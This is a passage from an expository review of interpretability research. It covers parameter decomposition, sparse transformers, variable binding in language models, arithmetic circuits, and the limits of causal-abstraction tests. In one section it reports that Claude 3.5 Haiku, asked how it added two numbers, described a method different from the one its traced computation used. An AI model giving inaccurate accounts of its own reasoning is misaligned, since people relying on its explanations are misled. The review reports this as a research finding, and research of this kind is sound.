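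Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, later that year. It divides each weight matrix into very simple parts and learns to predict how much each part matters for a given input. During training, it turns down the parts it predicts are unimportant by random amounts and penalizes any resulting change in the output. A part therefore counts as unimportant only if the output barely changes when some or all of it is removed, in many combinations with other parts. The method was less sensitive to its settings and could handle somewhat larger networks, though still only toy models.

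In November 2025, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs adapted stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, to transformers. In a toy model, the method recovered the two steps of an induction head. In GPT-2 small, it found parts of the weights that corresponded to concepts such as golf and basketball, but it is still far from decomposing the whole model into parts that people understand.

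Parameter decomposition has one clear advantage over attribution graphs. If the parts add up to the original weights, there is no separate error term, and the same procedure can be applied to attention weights and MLP weights. But even if the sum is exact, many of the parts may be impossible to interpret. Those parts would then make up the unexplained remainder, instead of error nodes.

### Training a model to be readable

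All these methods are used to explain a model after ordinary training has connected nearly everything in it to everything else. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to limit these connections during training. They trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, in the most extreme cases all but about one in a thousand, so that each neuron could affect only a few others.

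They tested the models on simple completions of Python code. In one task, a piece of text begins with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The circuit is short enough to describe in full:

1. One early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
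3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

Gao and colleagues found the circuit for a task by removing as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The parts that remained formed the circuit, and deleting them from the full model left it unable to do the task. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

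The researchers also traced how the model decides how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. This average becomes diluted in a long list, so the model should sometimes close too few brackets, and it did. As with the repeated names in GPT-2 small, the researchers could predict which inputs would cause errors because they knew the mechanism.

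At a given size, sparser models perform worse. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of equal ability. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These limits make the method impractical for building a leading commercial model.

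Sparse models, like the transformers that researchers restricted in order to convert them into programs, don't show how ordinary models work. Gao and colleagues have begun to train sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned connections that translate between their activations. If a change in the sparse model has the corresponding effect in the ordinary one, the sparse model's readable circuit might help explain both. Their results with this method are preliminary.

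### How much the traces cover

These figures can't be combined into a share of a whole model's computation. The 87% for GPT-2 small is a share of its performance on one kind of sentence. The 50% for the replacement model is the share of prompts with a matching next token, which doesn't depend on whether anyone understood the features. The quarter of prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku is the share on which researchers learned something they found satisfying. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that most current research addresses "only fragments" of the aim of reverse-engineering a network, and the table supports this.

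| Model | Behaviour | Method | Share explained | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer without MLPs | All next-token predictions | Reading the attention weights | Nearly all, as tables with billions of entries | A summary short enough to use |
| Two-layer transformer without MLPs | Continuing repeated sequences | Reading the weights and testing on random tokens | The main mechanism; no overall percentage | A detailed account of most other heads |
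| GPT-2 small | Choosing the indirect object | Path patching | 87% of the right name's lead | The MLP layers, and parts that mattered when researchers removed certain heads |
| 18-layer research model | Continuing general text | Replacement model | Same top token on 50% of selected prompts | How attention patterns form; transcoder errors |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rhymes, facts and other chosen cases | Attribution graphs | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | Attention patterns, inactive features and transcoder errors |
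| Toy networks and GPT-2 small | Known toy mechanisms; a few concepts | Parameter decomposition | The expected parts in toys; no percentage for GPT-2 small | Nearly all of GPT-2 small |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Simple completions of Python code | Training with few connections, then pruning | Enough of the circuit to do each task | Other behaviour, and ordinary models |

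## Do language models contain variables, bindings and rules?

Some traced circuits look like parts of a symbolic program. Induction heads can match any repeated token, even a meaningless one, and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small works in much the same way whichever names appear. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a mind needs more general machinery: variables that can hold any suitable value, a way to bind each value to its role, and rules that depend on the roles and not on the values.

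A trained network could exactly implement a program with variables, bindings and rules. Every variable would then have a counterpart among the activations, and changing the counterpart would always have the same effect as changing the variable in the program. A network could also approximate the program, with counterparts that usually behave like variables but carry extra information or fail on some inputs. Or it could give the right answers without any counterparts. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers have relied mainly on interventions.

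### Recurrent networks and tensor products

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) was an early attempt to find symbolic structure that nobody had designed into a network. It examined recurrent networks that compress a sequence into one list of numbers, then reproduce the sequence from it. The researchers trained a second network to approximate this list as a sum of Smolensky's tensor products, each binding an item to a role such as "third in the sequence".

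The imitation was very close for artificial sequences, so fillers and roles were a good description of the code the networks had learned. The researchers were less confident about networks trained on ordinary sentences, and concluded that existing training tasks might not be enough to produce robust structure. The result is evidence that the networks approximate a structure of fillers and roles, and it concerns how they store a sequence more than what they do with it.

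### Tags that bind a person to a country

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies binding with simple prompts. For example, the model is given a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and has to name the city Bob lives in. The pairing is new in each prompt, so the model can't have stored it in its weights and must represent it in its activations.

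They proposed that the model adds matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the two members of each pair:

Alice + person tag 1, France + country tag 1

Bob + person tag 2, Thailand + country tag 2.

Each name and tag is a list of numbers. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his. In the classical example, adding patterns together could not record who loves whom. But a transformer keeps a separate list for each token, so a tag on each list is enough to record which items belong together.

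If the tags bind the items, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to one item's activations and subtracted it from the other's. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion weights, still answered according to the original text.

| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
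|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random changes of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most persuasive. Either exchange alone ruins the answers, but making both restores them, as expected if all that matters is whether the tags match.

The tags also transferred between tasks. In texts with three pairs, where guessing would give 33%, the model answered 88% of questions about capitals correctly when the researchers replaced the tags with averaged ones from the same task. It answered 71% correctly with tags from a task about coloured shapes and 47% with tags from a task about biographies.

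Unlike the variable names in a program, the tags are not discrete. Mixtures of tags often work as tags, and when two tags are too similar, the model confuses them and its accuracy falls to about 50%. In a program, "x1" and "x2" are different names, however alike they look. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used another method of binding. Their results are strong evidence that the model has a general way to bind values, but this method only approximates symbolic binding.

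### Bindings in a long list

Feng and Steinhardt's texts had only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups. The prevailing view was that a model finds the relevant group's position in the list, then retrieves the answer from there.

To test this view, they ran a model on two texts. The first paired Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asked what Tim loves. The second paired Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the activations at the last token of the second text into the first run, just before the model retrieved its answer. The new answer depends on what information those activations contain.

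| Mechanism | What the copied activations record | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The group that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The positional mechanism mattered most near the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of a 20-group list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. There the model depended more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

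The reason for the seemingly roundabout reflexive mechanism is that attention heads draw only on earlier positions. The activations at "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" therefore can't contain "tea", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name with "tea" attached to it.

The researchers combined the mechanisms in a formula that scores every group in the list. The scores have a broad peak around the recorded position and a sharp bonus for each group that the other two mechanisms select. On one task, the formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's own probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, which was worse than treating every answer as equally likely (0.50). The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights.

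The formula is a symbolic redescription with named variables, short enough to read. But the system it describes is less reliable than a program that looks up names in a table, which would find the tenth entry as easily as the first. In one model, the blur grew worse when the researchers put 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups. They suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

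### Learning to follow a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on a task that requires variables in the programmer's sense. Each input was a 17-line program. A shorter example would be "a = 7", "b = a" and "c = b", followed by a query for the value of c. These chains of assignments had up to four steps, and other lines contained irrelevant chains.

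The network learned the task in stages. At first it learned only to answer with a number, and about 12% of its answers were correct. It then learned to pick the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains tended to start near the top. Much later in training, its accuracy exceeded 99.9%, wherever the answer was and however long the chain was.

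To find out how, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and traced where the change appeared in the network. In the short example, the value 7 would pass to the "a" in the second line, then to the "b" in the third, and finally to the question. The later steps happen in later layers. One attention head took part in two steps, which suggests that the network reuses some of its components.

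The researchers also found separate sets of directions in the network's activations for variable names and for their numerical values. Exchanging only the directions for numbers had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and exchanging only those for names did so 87% of the time. This separation is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, and the network learned it without any built-in mechanism for variables.

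The early shortcut survived, however. When the answer was on the first line, the network often copied it straight to the end within the first two layers. The general mechanism overrode the shortcut only where the shortcut would have given a wrong answer. The rule "follow the chain until you reach a number" therefore predicts nearly every output, but it misdescribes how the network produces some of them. A program could also follow a chain of any length by repeating one instruction, whereas a network that uses later layers for later steps eventually runs out of layers. The network only approximates the program, though very closely on the inputs it was trained for.

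### Attention heads that work with roles

In Wu and colleagues' task, the prompt includes the variable names. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which the model has to work out the roles itself. A prompt might contain "dog lamp dog" and "tree cup tree", followed by "pen shoe". The examples follow the pattern ABA, so the next word should be "pen", whereas with the pattern ABB it should be "shoe". The words are random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

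Llama3-70B, an openly available language model, got 95% of these problems right. Yang and colleagues traced its method to three groups of attention heads:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, compare the words in each example. At the second "dog" in "dog lamp dog", they record that it matches the first word, so it plays role A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, use the roles in the examples to predict the role of the missing word.
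3. **Retrieval heads**, in the later layers, find the word that plays that role in the unfinished example, which is "pen".

To separate roles from words, the researchers compared examples such as "dog lamp dog" and "lamp dog dog". Both end in the same word, but it plays role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the activations at that word from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the pattern the activations came from. The researchers also removed heads, starting with those they estimated to be most important, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they removed the least important heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

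The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads depended mainly on the role but also partly on the particular word. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably implements only an approximate version of the three-step procedure. They suggest that this dependence on the word might explain why the subject matter of a problem can affect a model's reasoning even when it should be irrelevant. Smolensky had similarly argued that the pattern for coffee would vary with its container.

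#### Varied data and the same mechanism

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out when such mechanisms develop. They calculated the average difference between the activations for ABA and ABB, then added or subtracted it. Their "flip rate" is how often this switched the network to the answer the other pattern required. A high flip rate indicates that the network represents the pattern separately from the words.

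| What varied | Less varied training | Flip rate | More varied training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules (100-token vocabulary) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that always played the same role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

The networks in the last row solved nearly every new problem of the familiar kind, whatever their flip rate. If each token always plays the same role, a network can memorize the roles instead of comparing the tokens. Li and Webb tested for this by reversing the roles. Networks with a 100-token vocabulary failed the test if every token's role had been fixed in training, despite their earlier accuracy. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed it.

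The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. An MLP with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though how it did so is still unknown.

Fodor and McLaughlin demand that a theory explain why a mind *must* be systematic. Li and Webb's networks are good evidence that systematic behaviour is possible without symbols built into the design. But they do not show why it is necessary, because networks with the same design can be systematic or not, depending on what they learn from.

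The transformers trained by Li and Webb developed only one of the three kinds of heads found in Llama3-70B's circuit, the symbol abstraction heads. They applied the rule differently, keeping the two candidate words in separate sets of directions and rotating these so that the correct word ended up where the output could use it. The main variable in these experiments had only two values, ABA and ABB, far fewer than the number of structures in a language.

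### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

Arithmetic is a natural place to look for a general rule, because schools teach one. Column addition works on numbers of any length by repeating the same step for each digit. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such a method in four language models and instead found a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb.

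Their detailed results come from Llama3-8B. When the prompt is "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads copy the numbers and the minus sign to the last position. MLP neurons in the second half of the network then raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons in each layer (1.5%) are enough to produce correct answers.

One of these neurons is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. The neurons' effects add up, so no single neuron has to identify the answer. The table illustrates this with four invented heuristics that each add one point to the scores of certain answers.

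| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic. When they removed every neuron of one type, accuracy on problems where that heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Removing the neurons whose heuristics fitted a particular problem also lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of other neurons.

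The model's mistakes also fit this account. More heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker, and a program for column addition could not fail in a comparable way.

These results count against an exact implementation of the school method in these models, but it is less clear whether they rule out every general method. GPT-J, one of the four models, also has the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. A neuron that responds to even numbers might depend on the helix's circle with period 2, and one that responds to a range might depend on its straight line. The heuristics could then be parts of a more general calculation. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not identify how the middle layers combine two numbers, so there is not yet enough evidence for this interpretation.

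Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic themselves and might have imposed human categories on the network. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, whereas column addition needs separate digits. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn a different method.

#### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other finds its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

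When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but the graph shows a different one. Someone who relied on the model's explanation would have attributed the wrong algorithm to it.

The two paths are more orderly than a large collection of heuristics. The last digit comes from addition modulo 10, and the same step works for 36 + 59 and 86 + 29. So this part of the computation behaves like a rule with variables, even though the whole computation differs from the rule in the model's explanation.

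### Marr's levels and the place of symbols

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a researcher can explain a system that processes information. The table applies them to addition.

| Level | Question | Answer for addition |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | Find the sum of two numbers |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Columns of digits, rotations on circles or many heuristics |
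| Implementation | What physically carries out those steps? | A brain, or a chip running a network |

The counting network and the difference network for the hall light are identical at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic level.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses these levels to propose a way to settle the classical debate. The traditional evidence for symbols in the human mind is that people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce endless new sentences and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do similar things to a considerable extent. For instance, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. So such behaviour can't show that human thinking uses symbols at the algorithmic level.

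Griffiths and colleagues still think symbols may be useful. The networks acquired these abilities from data that symbolic systems had produced, such as language, computer code and mathematics. A symbolic system may therefore be the right description of the problem, while the network's mechanism only approximates the solution. The researchers think the same may be true of people, who often reject a logically valid argument because they disbelieve its conclusion.

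Their proposal fits arithmetic well. "The model adds the numbers" describes the problem correctly and lets a reader identify mistakes. But it would be equally true of a model that used column addition, a helix or a memorized table, so it is not a translation of the mechanism. A symbolic description at the computational level is easy to obtain but explains little about how the network works.

In other tasks, symbols seem to describe the mechanism as well. The tags, the chains of variables and the ABA roles all have counterparts in the models that researchers can change with predictable results. This is consistent with the view of Griffiths and colleagues, who expect the truth to lie somewhere between networks that implement symbolic systems and networks that make symbols unnecessary. Taylor Webb, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote both studies of the ABA task, so the three papers are not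 independent.

The answer depends on the task, even for a single model. Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-70B handles ABA patterns with something close to variables and rules. It is also one of four models that Nikankin and colleagues found to do arithmetic with a collection of narrow heuristics.

### Did opacity hide symbolic structure?

The software developer Oliver Steele defends a stronger view in his essay *Reading Made-Up Minds*. Like Chris Olah, he compares a trained network to a compiled program. He argues that where interpretability succeeds, it mostly finds slots, pointers and variables. He concludes that the network's opacity was "symbolic structure in an unread encoding", not a lack of such structure.

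The experiments on binding and roles make this view more plausible than it was in 1988, but they can't establish it, because the successes are not a fair sample. Researchers chose tasks such as running a program or completing an ABA pattern because they can be solved by manipulating symbols. They also tested for variables they had already named. Computation without such variables would be less likely to appear among the successes and might remain unexplained. The arithmetic study also poses a difficulty for Steele, because researchers explained much of the models' behaviour without finding a compact program.

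A fairer test would sample a model's behaviors at random, including many for which nobody has a program in mind. Researchers would then count how often they found variables that pass an intervention test, and report the failures along with the successes.

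## When is a symbolic description true of the network, and is it the only one?

Most of the evidence for variables inside language models comes from changing activations and checking whether the output changes as a symbolic description predicts. A description that passes seems to be true of the network's mechanism as well as its behaviour, but the result depends on how researchers match symbols to activations. With enough freedom in the matching, almost any description can pass. Even under strict matching, incompatible descriptions sometimes pass the same test.

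### Rules that describe only behaviour

Researchers were extracting logical rules from trained networks long before mechanistic interpretability. In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, a program that gives a network chosen inputs, records its outputs, and builds a decision tree (nested if-then tests) to reproduce them. They judged a tree partly by its fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the tree and the network agree.

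This method would produce the same tree for both hall-light networks. If a is on, the light is on only when b is off, and if a is off, the light is on only when b is on. The tree has perfect fidelity on the four ordinary inputs, although one network counts switches and the other compares them. It describes only which inputs lead to which outputs, so its branches don't have to correspond to anything inside either network. A bank could still use such a tree to check whether a network rejects loan applicants for an illegal reason.

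Other extraction methods start from the weights. If a neuron has five on/off inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −3, it is active when at least four inputs are on. That rule describes part of the mechanism, but a large network would need a vast number of such rules, and most would be more complicated.

### Swapping a value between two runs

Causal abstraction is one criterion for whether a description fits a network's mechanism. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables has a counterpart in the network, and changing the variable has the same effect as changing the counterpart. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests this with *interchange interventions*, which take a value from one run and insert it into another.

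Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think it adds a and b first, then adds c. The test has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on 1, 2 and 3. The value of a + b is 3, and the output is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. The value of a + b is now 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace a + b with 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Do the same in the network. Record the activations that supposedly hold a + b while it processes 4, 5 and 6, and insert them while it processes 1, 2 and 3.

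If the network also outputs 12, its activations have played the role of the variable. The correct answers to the two original problems are 6 and 15, so the network has not simply solved one of them.

However, this result is not enough to identify a + b. Each number in the second problem is 3 larger than the corresponding number in the first, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. Taking the value from a problem with the numbers 2, 5 and 9 instead distinguishes between the possible pairs.

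| What the activations hold | Value from 4, 5, 6 | Value from 2, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 10 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network to match the algorithm for every pair of inputs. With whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

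A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. It can succeed even if the network never uses that property, whereas a swap succeeds only if the inserted activations affect the output.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences relate. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm can solve such problems by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. A transformer got 88% of them right, and the swaps indicated that it partly followed this algorithm. A recurrent network got only 46% right and did not follow it.

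Algorithms with several variables need more elaborate tests. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the formal theory, defines *recursive* interchange interventions, which insert a value taken from a run that researchers have already altered.

### Finding a variable across many neurons

Researchers can swap a + b only if they know which activations hold it. When several variables are spread across the same neurons, researchers need an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap one or more of those coordinates, then convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search trains the map to make the swaps succeed as often as possible.

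*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. A natural algorithm for this task has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, then compares them. Researchers found no groups of neurons that behaved like these variables, but when they rotated the space of activations, some of the new coordinates did.

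The definition of causal abstraction does not limit the map to rotations, which seem to add little to the network because they change only the axes.

### How a powerful map can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, they can match any network to any algorithm for its task. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

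1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order.
5. The network gives correct answers for the task.

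The theorem holds because an unlimited map can compute the algorithm itself. In the addition example, it can recover the inputs 1, 2 and 3 from the activations, calculate a + b = 3, and use the sum as one of the new coordinates. When researchers change that coordinate to 9, the map only has to convert the changed coordinates into activations that make the network output 12. Assumption 3 guarantees that such activations exist. The test therefore succeeds even if the network never adds a to b.

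The hall-light networks do not meet the second assumption. The counting network has the same activations whether only a or only b is on, so no map, however complex, could recover which switch is on from those activations. Much larger networks usually preserve more information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers almost certainly meet this assumption before training, if one ignores rounding.

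They also trained powerful maps to see whether the problem arises in practice. In a small network that compares pairs of objects, linear maps worked less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest where the network stores its variables. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, so this difference disappeared. Even in networks with random weights, the non-linear maps reached over 80% accuracy.

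The language-model experiments used the indirect-object task, with an algorithm that has one variable for the order of the names. In "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", the order is ABBA. A model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The researchers also matched the algorithm to smaller models that never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

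Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem. They argued that if running a program requires only some mapping from an object's physical states to the program's states, then running a program is trivial, because almost any object can do it. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as an even stronger argument for triviality, because the networks it covers pass a causal test.

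### What could justify limiting the maps?

A researcher who allows any map between a network and a symbolic description can always find a match. Researchers can allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, to prevent this, but they may then miss variables that the network encodes in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it.

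Networks seem to use linear codes, which is one reason to prefer linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have such codes. The circles for weekdays count as linear codes, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains a circle. But most searches have assumed linear codes, so their success is weak evidence that other codes are rare.

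Linear codes are also easy for a network to use, because a layer's weighted sums can directly read a quantity that lies along a direction. If researchers need an eight-layer map to recover a variable, a network with only two layers left probably can't recover it in the same way. The limits on what the rest of the network can compute are a better reason to restrict the map's complexity than simplicity alone, though they don't determine exactly how complex it may be.

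Researchers can also test whether a map works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A map that had found the model's own variable for the order of the names should have worked on the new names too. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited examples.

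Geiger, Harding and Icard give most weight to this kind of test. They cite a 2025 study in which Jing Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables, then used those variables to predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. In one task, the model must say whether a price lies between two numbers, and an unfamiliar version might change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. If the model uses the same variables for both currencies, researchers can expect it to answer correctly in both.

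### A false match with a linear map

Even a linear map can create a variable that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an absurd rule in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, giving "the man is" but "the woman are". A model that knows English doesn't follow this rule, but an interchange intervention can make it appear to.

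Suppose a network has one activation for gender and another for grammatical number. In this case, later layers ignore the first activation, and the verb is plural if the second is above zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new axes for the sum and difference of the two activations.

| Sentence | Gender | Number | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man … | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | is |
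| The woman … | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | is |
| The man, with the woman's sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | are |

Replacing the man's sum with the woman's, while keeping his difference, moves the number activation from −1 to 1, and the verb becomes plural. This happens because the map has joined a direction that separates the two sentences to an unrelated direction that changes the output. The researchers call this combination a parasite feature. It makes the swap wrongly suggest that gender controls the verb.

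They produced this effect in a real model, Pythia-1b, with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. No researcher would propose the gender rule, so that case is harmless. Their second case is more worrying because it involves the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a variable from a published benchmark. 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so inserting the second problem's carry value into the first should change the answer to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, they could not find the variable reliably with rotations, but they could with the more flexible maps.

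The match failed under further testing. One direction separated problems with a carry from problems without one, and a perpendicular direction moved the answer up or down by 10. When the researchers deleted both directions, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% normally. Another part of the model might have compensated for the loss, but this is strong evidence that the model does not depend on these directions. They could even train a map that used the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10.

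By contrast, for a genuine variable such as grammatical number in ordinary agreement, where "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are", the same direction could both separate the sentences and change the verb. So a high score on swaps is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about mechanism, even if the map is linear. Researchers should also check that the two directions match and that deleting the supposed variable harms performance.

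### One small network, many explanations

Rival descriptions can have causes other than a poor choice of map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria identify a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned the hall-light task, called "exclusive or" (XOR) in logic.

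Researchers can look for an explanation in two ways. They can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. Or they can propose an algorithm and search the network for its variables, as in the addition example. Méloux and colleagues tried both, and neither gave a unique answer:

- Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly.
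- A single circuit had several valid interpretations, each with different logical steps.
- Two different algorithms both passed the interchange tests with perfect accuracy.
- Each algorithm matched the network in several different places.

These explanations conflict because they have the same purpose and level of detail but differ on which steps the network takes or where it takes them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* likewise notes that the map between a given network and a given algorithm is not unique.

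The hall-light task is an extreme case because its four inputs give only sixteen pairs for an interchange test, so few experiments can rule out a wrong explanation. More varied inputs would help, as the half-set dimmers did. But a larger network has more possible circuits and more ways to group its activations, and nobody can check them all. We therefore can't infer from tiny networks how many explanations a language model has, only that a perfect score doesn't guarantee there is just one.

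Sawant and Krejčí call the idea that similar networks develop similar circuits a fundamental premise of the field. If it is false, they argue, researchers might have to discover a new procedure for every network. Méloux and colleagues' result is a problem even if the premise is true, because a circuit that recurs in many networks could have several interpretations in each.

### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

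The vocabulary of a description can also vary. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes. Larger dictionaries contained some information that smaller ones lacked, along with more specific versions of entries the smaller ones already had. They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries themselves, which split an entry for Einstein, for example, into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger dictionary therefore does more than add new basic units to a smaller one, and its entries may be divisible into simpler parts.

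In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported comparing autoencoders for Llama 3 8B that had the same size and training data but different random seeds, which set their starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries each had only about 30% of their entries in common.

Different dictionaries can describe the same activations accurately, but a rule about "the Einstein entry" may have no equivalent after the dictionary is retrained. Entries that recur across dictionary sizes and random seeds are better candidates for parts of the network's own code, although a consistent bias in the method could also make an entry recur.

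### Good scores for random transformers

An entry can also have a clear description without reflecting anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies they kept the trained table that converts tokens into numbers, and in others they randomized it too.

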